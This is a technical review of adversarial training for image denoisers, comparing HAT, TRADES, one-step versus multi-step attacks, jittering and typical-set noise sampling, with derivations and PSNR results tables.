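The mean squared error on ordinary noise rises very little at first, from 144.0 at α = 0 to 144.4 at α = 1 and 145.4 at α = 2, but it reaches 308 at α = 100. When c is near its best value, reducing it slightly hardly affects this error but reduces the movement under attack in direct proportion. The same reasoning suggests why a moderate penalty can add little ordinary error in a neural network. It does not predict the size of the gain, because a linear denoiser of this kind has no especially vulnerable directions for an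 attack to exploit.

### TRADES, the corresponding method for classifiers

HAT resembles TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced for classifiers in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They started by splitting a classifier's error rate under attack into two parts. The first is the share of images that the classifier already gets wrong without an attack, and the second is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to a decision boundary for the attack to push them across it.

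Both shares are hard to minimize directly because they count images and so change in jumps. TRADES replaces them with smooth functions. For two classes with labels c = +1 and c = −1, let g(u) be the classifier's score for an image u, with the sign of the score deciding the class. The training problem is

min over g of the average of [ φ(c · g(u)) + max over u′ of φ(g(u) · g(u′)/λ) ]

where u′ ranges over the permitted perturbed versions of u. The function φ is small when its argument is large and positive; the logistic loss is one example. The accuracy term is therefore small when the score has the same sign as the label, and the consistency term is small when the attacked and unattacked scores have the same sign. Only the accuracy term uses the label, just as only HAT's reconstruction term uses the clean picture.

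*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the version for more than two classes. Its consistency term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the predicted class probabilities differ between the attacked and unattacked images.

A small λ in TRADES corresponds to a large α in HAT. Zhang, Xing and colleagues illustrated the effect of λ with inputs on a line, where the correct label alternates between intervals no longer than the distance an attack can move an input. One classifier labels every clean input correctly, but an attack can fool it on all of them. Another labels every input positive and is wrong on half of them, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as λ grows and the second as λ approaches zero.

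In that example, the constant classifier is the best possible one under attack, but a constant denoiser would do worse than a normally trained one. Uniform grey would differ from a typical photograph by dozens of grey levels per pixel, whereas a normally trained DnCNN is off by about 12 under ObsAtk. Training a denoiser with a very large α therefore fails even if robustness is the only goal.

### HAT's attack and its penalty measure different distances

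In TRADES, the attack maximizes the consistency term itself. In HAT, the attack maximizes the distance from the clean picture, ‖f(y′) − x‖², while the penalty measures the distance from the unattacked output, ‖f(y) − f(y′)‖². To see the consequence, write a = f(y) − x for the error before the attack and d = f(y′) − f(y) for the movement. The error after the attack is a + d, and its squared length is

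‖a + d‖² = ‖a‖² + 2a·d + ‖d‖²

The attack cannot change a, so it maximizes 2a·d + ‖d‖². The product a·d is positive when the movement adds to the output's existing errors. ObsAtk therefore tends to find perturbations that make those errors worse, and may miss one that moves the output further in another direction. HAT penalizes the movement only for the perturbation that the attack found. This is a weaker constraint than Yan and colleagues describe when they state that the penalty ensures similar quality for any two noisy images in a small neighbourhood.

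HAT's choice to maximize the distance from the clean picture has a practical advantage if training uses only one attack step. This distance normally has a usable gradient at δ = 0, which comes entirely from the term 2a·d. The gradient of ‖d‖² is zero there because the movement is at its minimum, so an attack that maximizes the movement has to start from a small random perturbation. Choi and colleagues' attack, taken literally, starts with a zero gradient, because it measures the distance from the unattacked output and starts at the unattacked image.

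A disadvantage is that holding δ fixed during the update is no longer fully justified. The justification relied on δ maximizing the quantity that training minimizes, but ObsAtk's δ does not maximize the movement penalty. The update therefore only approximately descends HAT's loss.

### Why the two terms limit the error under attack

Yan and colleagues stated that minimizing both terms controls the worst-case error ‖f(y′) − x‖, but their argument contains no explicit bound. The following derivation supplies one; it is original to this reference and does not come from their paper. For any α > 0, the square of a length cannot be negative, so

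‖a/√α − √α·d‖² ≥ 0

Multiplying this out gives

2a·d ≤ (1/α)‖a‖² + α‖d‖²

Substituting it into the expression for ‖a + d‖² and writing the original terms back in gives

‖f(y′) − x‖² ≤ (1 + 1/α)‖f(y) − x‖² + (1 + α)‖f(y) − f(y′)‖²

The right-hand side is HAT's loss L multiplied by (1+α)²/α. This factor turns the first weight, 1/(1+α), into (1+α)/α = 1 + 1/α, and the second, α/(1+α), into 1 + α. Hence

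‖f(y′) − x‖² ≤ (1+α)²/α · L

A low HAT loss guarantees a low error on the attacked image y′. If y′ is the true worst case, no other permitted perturbation of y causes a larger error. If the attack is approximate, a low error is guaranteed only for the y′ it found.

The factor equals α + 2 + 1/α. Its smallest value is 4, at α = 1, and it is 4.5 at α = 2 and 12.1 at α = 10. It grows without limit as α approaches zero, where L no longer contains information about the movement, and as α approaches infinity, where L no longer contains information about the ordinary error.

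This does not prove that α = 1 is the best setting, because L also depends on α. Suppose that a denoiser has a typical error of 7 grey levels per pixel on y and that the attack moves its output by 4. At α = 1 the loss per pixel is (49 + 16)/2 = 32.5, and the bound is 4 × 32.5 = 130, or 11.4 grey levels. At α = 2 the loss is (49 + 32)/3 = 27, and the bound is 4.5 × 27 = 121.5, or 11.0 grey levels, which is tighter even though the factor is larger. For a fixed denoiser the bound is tightest when α equals the ratio of error to movement. Here that ratio is 7/4 = 1.75, and the bound is exactly 7 + 4 = 11 grey levels.

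The right α has to be found by experiment. Training with a different α produces a different network, and no inequality can predict that network's error or movement. An upper bound may also be well above the actual error, because the movement need not be in the same direction as the existing error.

### Settings

Yan and colleagues settled on α = 1 for their tests of robustness to attacks and α = 2 for those on camera noise, after trying a range of values. During training they used one step of ObsAtk with a budget of 5/255 per pixel. For a greyscale patch of 50×50 pixels, √m is 50, so the perturbation can have a length of up to ρ = 5 × 50 = 250 grey levels. If the gradient step is long enough to reach the budget, the attack simply gives

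δ = ρ · h/‖h‖

where h is the gradient after subtraction of its mean. Apart from clipping at black and white, the step size then no longer matters.

One step finds the worst perturbation only to the extent that the network is approximately linear over the distance ρ. A network could in principle become stable along its initial gradient but remain weak in directions that only a multi-step attack would reach. Yan and colleagues' tests partly check for this, since they use five steps and include a budget of 7/255, larger than the training budget.

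For SIDD, Yan and colleagues raised the maximum level of the Gaussian noise from the usual 25/255 to 50/255. According to the training formula, the perturbation is added to this noise. In the tests, they instead reduced the Gaussian noise to compensate for the perturbation. The difference is small at the highest levels. If the two parts are nearly orthogonal, noise of 25/255 and a perturbation of 5/255 combine to about 25.5/255.

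As the budget ρ approaches zero, y′ approaches y and the penalty disappears, leaving only normal training. If ρ is much larger than the noise, the attacked images may stop resembling noisy photographs. ObsAtk requires only that the perturbation average zero, so a large one can concentrate on edges or textures instead of spreading over the picture as natural noise does. Yan and colleagues measured how α and ρ affect results on camera noise.

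Unlike adversarial-only training, HAT includes ordinary noisy images and penalizes the change an attack causes in the output, instead of the error on the attacked image. Yan and colleagues compared HAT with normal and adversarial-only training, but not with an equal mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. Ning and colleagues compared their mixture only with the original network. If HAT does better than adversarial-only training, these experiments cannot show whether the penalty is responsible or whether adding ordinary images under a single loss would have been enough.

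### What the training costs

A normal update needs one forward pass through the network to compute the output and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each attack step adds one of each, so adversarial-only training with K attack steps needs K + 1 of each per patch, as it does for classifiers. HAT also trains on y, so it needs K + 2 of each. The equal mixture needs the same number if it includes both y and its adversarial version for every patch.

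An attack step takes somewhat less computation than a training pass because it does not need the gradient for the weights. In a convolutional layer, computing that gradient takes roughly as much work as computing the output or the gradient for the input, which are needed for both training and attacks. The last column of the table accounts for this difference.

| Training | Attack steps | Forward passes | Backward passes | Approximate cost |
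|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial-only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.7 |
| HAT | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Equal mixture | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5.3 |

HAT with one attack step therefore adds two forward and two backward passes to each update. Reusing the output f(y) from the attack in the loss would save one forward pass and lower the compute to about 2.3 times that of normal training. The number of attack steps affects compute much more than the choice of loss does. With 50 steps, the number in Choi and colleagues' attacks, even adversarial-only training would take 51 forward and 51 backward passes per update. The finished denoiser processes a picture as fast as a normally trained one.

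## How much protection against attacks does this give, and at what cost?

In 2022, Yan and colleagues trained three versions of DnCNN, one normally, one on attacked images only, and one with HAT at α = 1. They ran five rounds of ObsAtk against each network. The table gives the average PSNR in decibels on the Berkeley photographs, which are grey in Set68 and in colour in BSD68. The last three columns are for attacks with budgets of 3, 5 and 7 grey levels per pixel.

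| Test set and total noise level | Training | Gaussian | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set68, 15/255 | Normal | 31.68 | 27.98 | 26.66 | 26.08 |
| | Adversarial-only | 31.53 | 28.74 | 27.43 | 26.68 |
| | HAT | 31.36 | 29.52 | 28.34 | 27.34 |
| Set68, 25/255 | Normal | 29.16 | 26.20 | 24.26 | 23.12 |
| | Adversarial-only | 29.05 | 27.02 | 25.51 | 24.34 |
| | HAT | 28.88 | 27.48 | 26.40 | 25.32 |
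| BSD68, 15/255 | Normal | 33.98 | 31.09 | 29.31 | 27.84 |
| | Adversarial-only | 33.45 | 31.10 | 29.79 | 28.63 |
| | HAT | 33.67 | 31.38 | 30.03 | 28.80 |
| BSD68, 25/255 | Normal | 31.25 | 28.93 | 27.44 | 26.08 |
| | Adversarial-only | 30.64 | 28.81 | 27.67 | 26.64 |
| | HAT | 30.98 | 29.18 | 28.02 | 26.93 |

### What HAT gains and loses

On Set68 at 15/255, the HAT network scores 1.26 dB higher than the normally trained network under the attack with a budget of 7. Its squared error is a quarter lower, and its typical error is 11.0 grey levels per pixel instead of 12.7. The attack still does most of its damage, lowering the HAT network's score by 4.0 dB from its score on Gaussian noise, compared with 5.6 dB for the normally trained network. Of that 1.6 dB difference, 0.3 dB is due to HAT's lower score on Gaussian noise.

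Assuming, as before, that perturbation and noise are nearly orthogonal, the attacked input is off by 11.2 grey levels with a budget of 5. The normally trained network makes it slightly worse, at 11.8 levels, while HAT improves it modestly, to 9.8. With a budget of 7, the input is off by about 10.6 levels and HAT's output by 11.0, so denoising still makes the image slightly worse. HAT gains more at a noise level of 25/255, where it adds 2.1 dB with a budget of 5 and 2.2 dB with a budget of 7.

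On plain Gaussian noise, HAT lowers PSNR by 0.27 to 0.41 dB across the four test sets, which means 6 to 10% more squared error. This drop is about as large as the lead that the best methods before DnCNN had over BM3D. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable even for a linear filter, as the next section explains.

Whether HAT lowers the average error depends on how often attacks occur. On Set68 at 15/255, it raises the mean squared error by about 3 on ordinary noisy images and lowers it by about 40 on images attacked with a budget of 7. The average error therefore falls only if more than about one image in 13 is attacked. For colour photographs at 25/255 and a budget of 5, the threshold is about one in six.

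That threshold is higher because HAT gains less in colour. On BSD68 at 25/255, HAT raises the colour network's score under the attack with a budget of 5 from 27.44 to 28.02 dB, a gain of 0.58 dB. On Kodak24 the gain is 0.69 dB. There is less loss to recover in colour, since this attack lowers the normally trained colour network's score by 3.8 dB and the greyscale one's by 4.9 dB. HAT also recovers a smaller share of that loss, because the colour network still loses 3.0 dB after HAT, while the greyscale one loses 2.5 dB. Yan and colleagues did not explain this. They trained the colour and greyscale networks on different sets of photographs, so colour may not be the only cause.

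Adversarial-only training never includes plain Gaussian noise, yet it handles such noise better than one might expect. In greyscale it loses only 0.11 to 0.15 dB compared with normal training, at most half of HAT's loss. In colour it loses 0.53 to 0.76 dB, more than HAT, and it gives no protection against the weakest attack. On BSD68 at noise level 25/255 with a budget of 3, the network scores 28.81 dB, slightly below the normally trained one. Under attack, HAT beats adversarial-only training by 0.17 to 0.98 dB in all 24 combinations of test set, noise level and budget.

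When Yan and colleagues varied α, the weight on the movement penalty, for colour networks, robustness peaked around α = 1 or 2 and declined above that, while the score on Gaussian noise fell as α rose. This fits the inequality derived for HAT's loss, since a large α lets the ordinary error grow.

### Did the equal mixture cost nothing?

Ning and colleagues described a much better trade-off in 2023. They reported that training on equal numbers of Gaussian and attacked images reduced the attack's average damage on Set12 from about 0.8 to 0.1 dB, with no loss on Gaussian noise.

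The table behind this claim is ambiguous. It has a row labelled "Gauss", which averages 29.6 dB, and a row labelled "Adv", which averages 29.7 dB and carries the note "+0.1". There are two plausible readings:

- The labels refer to the test images, as they do in Ning and colleagues' other tables. The retrained network then does 0.1 dB better on attacked images than on ordinary ones. On Gaussian noise it scores 0.2 dB less than the original DnCNN, which averaged 29.8 dB in the main experiment, so there is a small cost after all.
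- The labels refer to the training, and both networks faced Gaussian noise. Retraining then raised the Gaussian score by 0.1 dB, but the table contains no results under attack, and its 29.6 dB for the original network conflicts with the earlier 29.8 dB.

An example picture favours the first reading. Retraining raised its score under attack from 29.07 to 29.92 dB and cut the loss caused by the attack from 0.89 to 0.16 dB. On all three quality measures that Ning and colleagues used, its score before retraining matches that of the cameraman picture in the main experiment, and its score after retraining matches the cameraman's entry in the "Adv" row. However, a score of 29.92 dB after a loss of 0.16 dB implies 30.08 dB on plain Gaussian noise, whereas the "Gauss" row lists 29.8 dB for the cameraman. By the table's figures, the attack slightly raised the score instead of lowering it.

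It is also unclear which network the test attacks targeted. Ning and colleagues generated them again "on DnCNN and DnCNN-B", which could mean the original networks or the retrained ones. If they used the originals, the experiment measured only whether perturbations computed for the original network still work on the retrained one. That would explain why the attacked images came out 0.1 dB better, since a perturbation computed for the retrained network should not help it.

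A weaker attack alone does not explain the lack of a loss on Gaussian noise, because Denoising-PGD and ObsAtk are about equally strong against similar networks. The blind DnCNN-B loses about 4.0 dB on Set12 under Denoising-PGD with a limit of 3 grey levels, and Yan and colleagues' blind DnCNN loses 3.9 dB under ObsAtk with a budget of 3, on the same pictures at the same noise level. The original damage of 0.8 dB matches the non-blind DnCNN, which was fairly robust before any adversarial training. Adversarial training may not need to change such a network much, which may be why it loses little on Gaussian noise.

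The attack budget used in training probably matters too. HAT trained with a budget of 5. In the linear denoiser from the previous section, the penalty acts like extra noise variance proportional to the square of the budget, so a budget of 5 adds 2.8 times as much as a budget of 3.

The loss in performance may also have been too small to detect. In greyscale, Yan and colleagues' adversarial-only training lost about 0.15 dB on Gaussian noise even with the larger budget. Ning and colleagues' scores for the original DnCNN on Set12 differ by 0.6 dB between experiments, from 29.8 to 30.40 dB, so a loss of 0.15 dB could easily go unnoticed. In 2024, Ning and colleagues themselves described traditional adversarial training as improving robustness but reducing performance. Training the same blind network with HAT and with the equal mixture, and attacking both with the same method, would show whether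 the mixture really loses less performance.

### How one-step attacks can mislead

All these scores depend on how well the attacks find damaging perturbations. HAT trains on one-step attacks, and Yan and colleagues tested it with five-step attacks that started only from δ = 0. A small invented example shows what such a search can miss.

Suppose that a perturbation has only two components, a and b, that the budget is a² + b² ≤ 25, and that the squared error under attack is

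E = 40 + 2a + 4b²

The gradient at a = b = 0 is (2, 0), so a one-step attack moves to (5, 0), where the error is 50. This makes the network look robust, even though the error at (0, 5) is 140.

More steps from the same starting point don't help here, because the gradient has no b component as long as b is zero. Starting slightly away from zero, at (0, 0.1), does help. With a step size of 1, the attack moves to (2, 0.9), then to about (2.2, 4.5), then to about (0.5, 5.0), where the error is 140. In a real network the gradient is rarely exactly zero in the harmful direction, so repeated steps from zero may well find that direction, but nobody can tell in advance how many steps it takes.

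One-step training can create this kind of blind spot because the training loss also falls if only the gradient at the starting point changes, so that the attack moves in a harmless direction. In the extreme case, which researchers working on classifiers call catastrophic overfitting, the network withstands one-step attacks almost perfectly but fails against PGD. Ning and colleagues warned in 2023 that many defences merely hide the gradient and fail against stronger attacks. They treated adversarial training as the exception, but it may have the same problem when it uses one-step attacks.

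### Tests with up to 20 steps

Agnihotri, Gandikota and colleagues (2023), in *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration*, tested one-step training with stronger attacks on models that remove motion blur, not noise. They used the GoPro dataset, which has 2,103 training images and 1,111 test images with realistic blur. They attacked Restormer and two simplified versions of it (Baseline and NAFNet). They also tested a design between Baseline and NAFNet, once with the smooth activation function GELU and once with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

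Adversarial training perturbed half of the images in each batch with a single sign-of-the-gradient step of 8 grey levels and left the other half unchanged. The networks were then tested against 5, 10 and 20 steps of CosPGD, a variant of PGD that gives less weight to pixels whose error is already large. The limit was again about 8 grey levels per pixel. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

| Network | Training | No attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
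|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | Normal | 31.99 | 11.36 | 9.05 | 7.59 |
| | Mixture | 30.25 | 24.49 | 23.48 | 21.58 |
| Baseline | Normal | 32.48 | 10.15 | 8.71 | 7.85 |
| | Mixture | 30.37 | 15.47 | 13.75 | 12.25 |
| NAFNet | Normal | 32.87 | 8.67 | 6.68 | 5.81 |
| | Mixture | 29.91 | 17.33 | 14.68 | 12.30 |
| Intermediate, GELU | Normal | 29.93 | 6.02 | 5.82 | 5.72 |
| | Mixture | 29.00 | 24.02 | 22.01 | 20.15 |
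| Intermediate, ReLU | Normal | 30.39 | 13.87 | 11.63 | 10.29 |
| | Mixture | 28.49 | 23.90 | 22.46 | 21.85 |

Adversarial training makes every network much more robust, even against a 20-step attack. But testing with only 5 steps clearly overestimates the trained networks' robustness, since they lose another 2.1 to 5.0 dB when the attack goes from 5 to 20 steps. Restormer loses more between 10 and 20 steps than between 5 and 10, so its worst-case performance is probably even lower than the 20-step result.

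The ranking of the trained networks also changes with the number of steps. NAFNet leads Baseline by almost 2 dB after 5 steps, but the two are level after 20. Restormer is ahead of the intermediate network with ReLU after 5 steps but behind it after 20.

A one-step test can be far more misleading. Agnihotri and colleagues also ran CosPGD with a limit of only about 2 grey levels, using steps large enough to reach the limit at once. After one step, the normally trained intermediate network with GELU scored 25.14 dB, ahead of NAFNet at 22.54 dB and Baseline at 21.38 dB. After three steps it scored 10.37 dB, while NAFNet scored 18.80 dB and Baseline 17.19 dB. The same intermediate network trained on the mixture scored between 25.2 and 25.5 dB after one, three or five steps, so one-step training did protect it against this small perturbation.

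How robust a denoiser appears depends on both the attack and the number of steps it runs. *CosPGD* (2023) found that ordinary PGD made the normally trained NAFNet look about as robust as the Baseline model until the attack had run for 20 steps, whereas CosPGD exposed NAFNet's weakness after three.

### What this implies for HAT

These results cannot be used to calculate how much to subtract from HAT's scores, because removing blur is a different problem from removing noise, the networks differ, and a limit of 8 grey levels allows larger perturbations than any used to test HAT. More attack steps also hurt normally trained networks, so the gain from adversarial training does not necessarily shrink. As the number of steps rose from 5 to 20, Restormer's gain from the mixture grew from 13.1 to 14.0 dB, while NAFNet's fell from 8.7 to 6.5 dB.

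HAT almost certainly did not overfit completely to its one-step attack, because its performance would then probably have collapsed under a five-step attack. Instead, its performance on Set68 at 25/255 fell gradually, from 27.48 to 26.40 and then 25.32 dB, as the attack budget rose from 3 to 7. HAT also stayed ahead of normal training at a budget larger than the one it trained with. Its lead over normal training in greyscale, up to 2.2 dB, is therefore fairly credible. Its lead over adversarial-only training is less certain, because it is below 1 dB everywhere and stronger attacks reversed differences of that size between the deblurring networks.

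In his 2022 thesis, Yan tested classifiers more rigorously than denoisers. He reported classifier results under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one that needs no gradient, but the chapter on denoisers has no corresponding table. AutoAttack expects class labels, so it would need to be adapted for denoisers. Its gradient-based attacks could use the squared error instead of a classification loss.

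An attack adapted to HAT could be simple, because HAT adds no random step or extra filter that blocks the gradient. The obvious improvements are to use more steps and several random starting points, and to count the worst result for each image. A tester would raise the number of steps until the score stopped falling. It suggests a poor search if random noise of the same size, or perturbations computed for another denoiser, do more harm than perturbations computed for the network itself. With 20 steps and 10 starting points, the whole test takes about 200 forward and backward passes per image, a small fraction of the computation needed for training.

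### The cost in other restoration tasks

Adversarial training reduced quality on unattacked images more for the deblurring networks than for the denoisers. Restormer lost 1.7 dB, Baseline 2.1 dB and NAFNet 3.0 dB, compared with about 0.3 dB for HAT on Gaussian noise. One likely reason is that the deblurring networks were trained with a larger perturbation. Another is that blur weakens fine detail, so a deblurring network has to amplify that detail, and it also amplifies perturbations of similar structure. Limiting this amplification protects the output but leaves it blurrier. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledged that the images from their more robust networks were still considerably blurred.

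Network design affected the result more than anything that Yan and colleagues varied. After the same kind of training, Restormer scored 24.49 dB under a five-step attack and Baseline scored 15.47 dB. Agnihotri and colleagues suggested that adversarial training works better on Restormer because of its self-attention, which its simplified versions lack, and that its larger size may help too. But self-attention may not be the main reason, because in their own tests the intermediate network with GELU reached 24.02 dB without it. That network differs from Baseline only in using a simpler way to weight its internal channels. Agnihotri and colleagues gave one score per network and didn't report how much scores varied between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

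CT and MRI reconstruction is even less like denoising, because the network has to recover an image from indirect measurements. Ning and colleagues cited a 2023 paper by Genzel, Macdonald and März, who argued that even standard networks for such inverse problems resist adversarial perturbations. The blind denoisers that lost about 4 dB show that not every network that outputs an image has this resistance. In a scanner, the perturbation would affect the measurements rather than the pixels, so a budget in grey levels has no direct equivalent, and HAT's results on photographs do not predict its benefits or drawbacks for CT and MRI.

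## Can random noise replace the attack during training?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it computes a new attack for every training image. Generating random noise takes almost none, and researchers have tried two ways of training with it instead. Jittering adds extra Gaussian noise to the training inputs. Typical-set sampling draws the usual training noise several times and keeps the least probable sample.

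In an early experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier on randomly changed inputs, which gave it almost no protection against attacks. The random changes may have been too weak, because for a linear denoiser, random noise has to be much stronger than the attack it replaces.

### A linear filter under attack

This example and its figures are original to this report. It uses the filter f(y) = ay, with all pixel values measured relative to the picture's average brightness. The clean values have a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, the noise level is 25/255, and the attack budget is 5 grey levels per pixel.

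The filter shrinks the contrast of the picture, which causes an error of (1 − a)·50 per pixel, and it lets through noise of a·25. These two errors are unrelated, so their squares add up:

E(a) = √((1 − a)²·50² + a²·25²)

An attack can move the output by at most 5a per pixel. The worst perturbation has the same pattern as the error that is already there, so the movement adds to it in full. For a picture with many pixels, the root-mean-square error under attack is therefore

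E(a) + 5a

Normal training minimizes E(a) alone, which gives a = 2500/3125 = 0.8. The error is then 22.4 grey levels without an attack and 26.4 with one. Random noise of 5 grey levels would raise the error from 22.4 to only 22.7, because random noise hardly ever lines up with the existing error.

The error under attack is lowest at a ≈ 0.764. This robust filter lowers the error under attack by 0.09 grey levels, from 26.36 to 26.27, but raises the error without an attack by the same amount, from 22.36 to 22.45, so there is very little to gain at this budget. With a budget of 25 per pixel, the best value is a = 0.6, which lowers the error under attack from 42.4 to 40.0 and raises the error without an attack from 22.4 to 25.0.

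Training on extra random noise of level w also lowers a:

a = 2500 / (3125 + w²)

To find the w that produces the robust filter, set the derivative of E(a) + 5a to zero and rearrange:

a = 2500 / (3125 + 5·E(a)/a)

Training with random jitter of w grey levels gives the same filter as adversarial training if w² = 5·E(a)/a, where 5 is the attack budget in grey levels. Here w² is 5 × 22.45/0.764 ≈ 147, so w is about 12.1 grey levels, or 2.4 times the attack budget. Jitter of 5 grey levels would lower a only to 0.794, less than a fifth of the way from the ordinary filter to the robust one.

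Adding two independent Gaussian noises gives a stronger Gaussian noise. Noise of level 25 and jitter of level 12.1 combine to √(625 + 147) ≈ 27.8, so jittering here means training the filter for noise of 27.8/255 and using it at 25/255.

HAT can produce this filter too. In the earlier linear example, HAT's movement penalty had the same effect as adding noise variance of α times the squared budget. Matching the extra variance of 147 with a budget of 5 requires α = 147/25 ≈ 5.9. The bound derived for HAT is tightest at this same α, which equals the ratio of the robust filter's ordinary error to its movement under attack (22.45/3.82).

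As long as the noise is unrelated to the picture, this filter's error depends only on the noise level, not the noise type. The robust filter does slightly worse than the ordinary one at a noise level of 25/255 and better above about 26.4/255, whether the noise is Gaussian, uniform or correlated between pixels. Any advantage the robust filter has on unseen noise in this example therefore comes from the noise being stronger.

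### What theory proves about jittering

In *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (2023), Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel proved this equivalence for a larger class of denoisers. In their model, the clean signals lie in a subspace, so they vary in only d of the n dimensions. The noise is Gaussian, and the denoiser multiplies its input by a symmetric matrix. The denoiser is chosen to minimize the average squared error under the worst perturbation up to a fixed size.

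As d grows without limit, the best matrix does two things. It projects the input onto the subspace, which removes all noise outside it, and then multiplies the result by a factor a. If s, σ and r are the signal, noise and budget per dimension of the subspace, the factor is

a = (s² − r·s·σ / √(s² + σ² − r²)) / (s² + σ²)

With s = 50, σ = 25 and r = 5 this gives the 0.764 of the linear filter.

The proof is difficult because the worst perturbation of a general matrix has no explicit formula. Krainovic and colleagues therefore derived a lower limit on the worst-case error of every symmetric matrix and showed that the scaled projection reaches it. Jittering also leads to a scaled projection, whose factor falls as the jitter increases, so some level of jitter always gives the most robust denoiser. They give an explicit formula for that level.

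The formula for a holds only while the budget is smaller than the signal. Beyond that point the best denoiser outputs zero, because the perturbation could cancel the signal completely. Below it, the squared error per dimension without an attack is

s²σ² / (s² + σ² − r²)

which rises with r. In this model, then, more robustness always costs some accuracy on ordinary noise.

Jittering is generally not optimal when the task involves more than removing noise. Blur, for instance, weakens fine detail more than coarse structure. A robust linear filter then has to treat each component differently, whereas jittering adds the same amount of noise to all of them. Krainovic and colleagues derived a conjecture for the best filter in this case. They did not prove it, but it agreed with adversarially trained linear filters in their simulations. The jittered filters had a somewhat higher worst-case error,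 but the gap was small compared with the worst-case error of filters trained without any protection.

### Jittering on neural networks

Photographs do not lie in a known subspace, and neural denoisers aren't linear, so Krainovic and colleagues also ran experiments. They used a U-net, a convolutional network that processes an image at several resolutions. For denoising, they trained it on about 34,000 colour crops of 128×128 pixels and tested it on 2,000 full-size images. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is about 64 on the 0–255 scale if the pixel values run from 0 to 1.

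They compared normal training, adversarial training and jittering, and attacked each network with perturbations computed for it. The largest perturbations had up to 30% of the picture's energy (the sum of its squared pixel values). Even 3% is a lot, because in a picture with a root-mean-square value of 128 it amounts to about 22 grey levels per pixel, three times the largest budget that Yan and colleagues used in ObsAtk.

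For denoising, jittering made the U-net as robust as adversarial training did. At larger perturbation budgets, the jittered networks also had lower errors on ordinary noisy images. This is better evidence than a test with perturbations computed for another network, and it includes the U-net, which the proof does not cover. In one-step adversarial training, the network can adapt to the attack. Jittering avoids this risk because it uses no attack during training.

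However, the normally trained U-net was already fairly robust as a denoiser, so neither method could make it much more robust. Krainovic and colleagues found that normally trained networks were much less robust at removing blur and at reconstructing MRI scans from incomplete measurements. Jittering still helped on these tasks, but less than adversarial training did.

Earlier studies of other reconstruction tasks also reached different conclusions. Krainovic and colleagues cite Genzel, Macdonald and März, who suggested in 2022 that jittering can improve worst-case robustness. They also cite a 2022 study by Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller, in which a deblurring network trained with jitter remained sensitive to attacks. Jittering is not optimal for deblurring, even in theory. The deblurring study also used a fixed level of jitter, whereas in the linear example the right level depends on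 the budget.

Krainovic and colleagues chose the jitter level by training networks on a grid of levels and testing each network under attack. The best levels for denoising closely matched the theoretical formula. The formula requires a subspace dimension, which is not known for photographs, so they assumed 32,000 out of 49,152. The agreement is therefore better evidence for the shape of the predicted curve than for its exact height.

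Searching for the right jitter level adds training time. Adversarial training with three attack steps took 9.7 hours on one graphics processor, while jittering and normal training each took 3.0 hours. Trying four jitter levels would therefore take about 12 hours, longer than a single run of adversarial training. But the same set of jittered networks can be used for every attack budget, while adversarial training needs a new run for each. Anyone who trusts the formula to set the jitter level can skip the search.

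### Blurrier pictures

Jitter and adversarial training produced different images even when their robustness scores were equal. Training with jitter chosen for large perturbations made the U-net's images smoother than adversarial training did, and the difference was greatest in deblurring. A network trained for stronger noise than it receives would be expected to do this, because it removes some fine detail along with the noise.

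Krainovic and colleagues also tried to obtain the effect of jittering without adding noise. For a small amount of jitter w with level σ_w, they approximated the average training loss as

‖f(y) − x‖² + σ_w² · ‖J‖²

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of all the rates at which each output pixel changes with each input pixel, and ‖J‖² is the sum of their squares. The second term is the average squared movement of the output under random noise. HAT's penalty has the same purpose but measures the movement under an attack. A direction in which the network is extremely sensitive therefore counts fully in HAT, while in jittering it is averaged with thousands of harmless ones.

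Training with this formula, called Jacobian regularization, made a greyscale denoiser about as robust as jittering did, without the extra smoothing. Its error on ordinary noisy images was slightly higher, and each pass through the training images took about four times as long, making it no faster than adversarial training with three attack steps. Penalizing large network weights has the same effect as jittering in the linear model, but in the neural network it worked worse than either method.

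The agreement between jittering and adversarial training may also depend on the network. Krainovic and colleagues trained each denoiser for one noise level, so jittering made it smooth as if the noise were stronger. The DnCNN networks that Yan and colleagues tested are blind and were trained on noise levels from 0 to 25/255. Jitter of 12/255 would only shift that range to between 12 and 28/255. A blind network can estimate the noise level from the picture, so it may smooth a picture with noise of 25/255 no more than it would if trained without jitter. Jittering may therefore protect blind denoisers much less, but nobody seems to have compared it with HAT on such a network.

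Krainovic and colleagues tested denoising only with Gaussian noise, so their results do not show whether a jittered network handles camera noise better. They also inferred that slight noise in real training data makes networks somewhat more robust. But jittering adds noise to the input and not to the target. If the "clean" photograph is itself slightly noisy, that noise appears in both the input and the target, and the network learns to keep it.

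### The typical set of Gaussian noise

Ning and colleagues proposed a similar remedy in 2024, based on a different theory. They had found that perturbations computed for one denoiser often harm others, and they attributed this to the Gaussian noise that all these networks train on. They used the typical set, a concept from information theory, to describe which noise a network encounters in training.

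If p(v) is the probability density of a noise pattern v with m pixels, the typical set contains every v for which

| −(1/m)·log p(v) − h | ≤ ε

Here h is the differential entropy of the noise in one pixel, which is the average of −log of its density. However small the tolerance ε > 0, a random draw almost certainly falls in the set if there are enough pixels, because the average of −log density over many independent pixels is close to its expected value, h.

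For white Gaussian noise of level σ, the definition becomes very simple. With natural logarithms, the left-hand side equals

½ · | ‖v‖²/(mσ²) − 1 |

so the typical set contains the patterns whose mean squared value is close to σ². Geometrically it is a thin shell around a sphere of radius σ√m. In a patch of 50×50 pixels with noise of 25/255, the actual root-mean-square value of the noise usually differs from 25 by only about 0.35 grey levels. A network trained at that single level practically never receives noise of 24 or 26.

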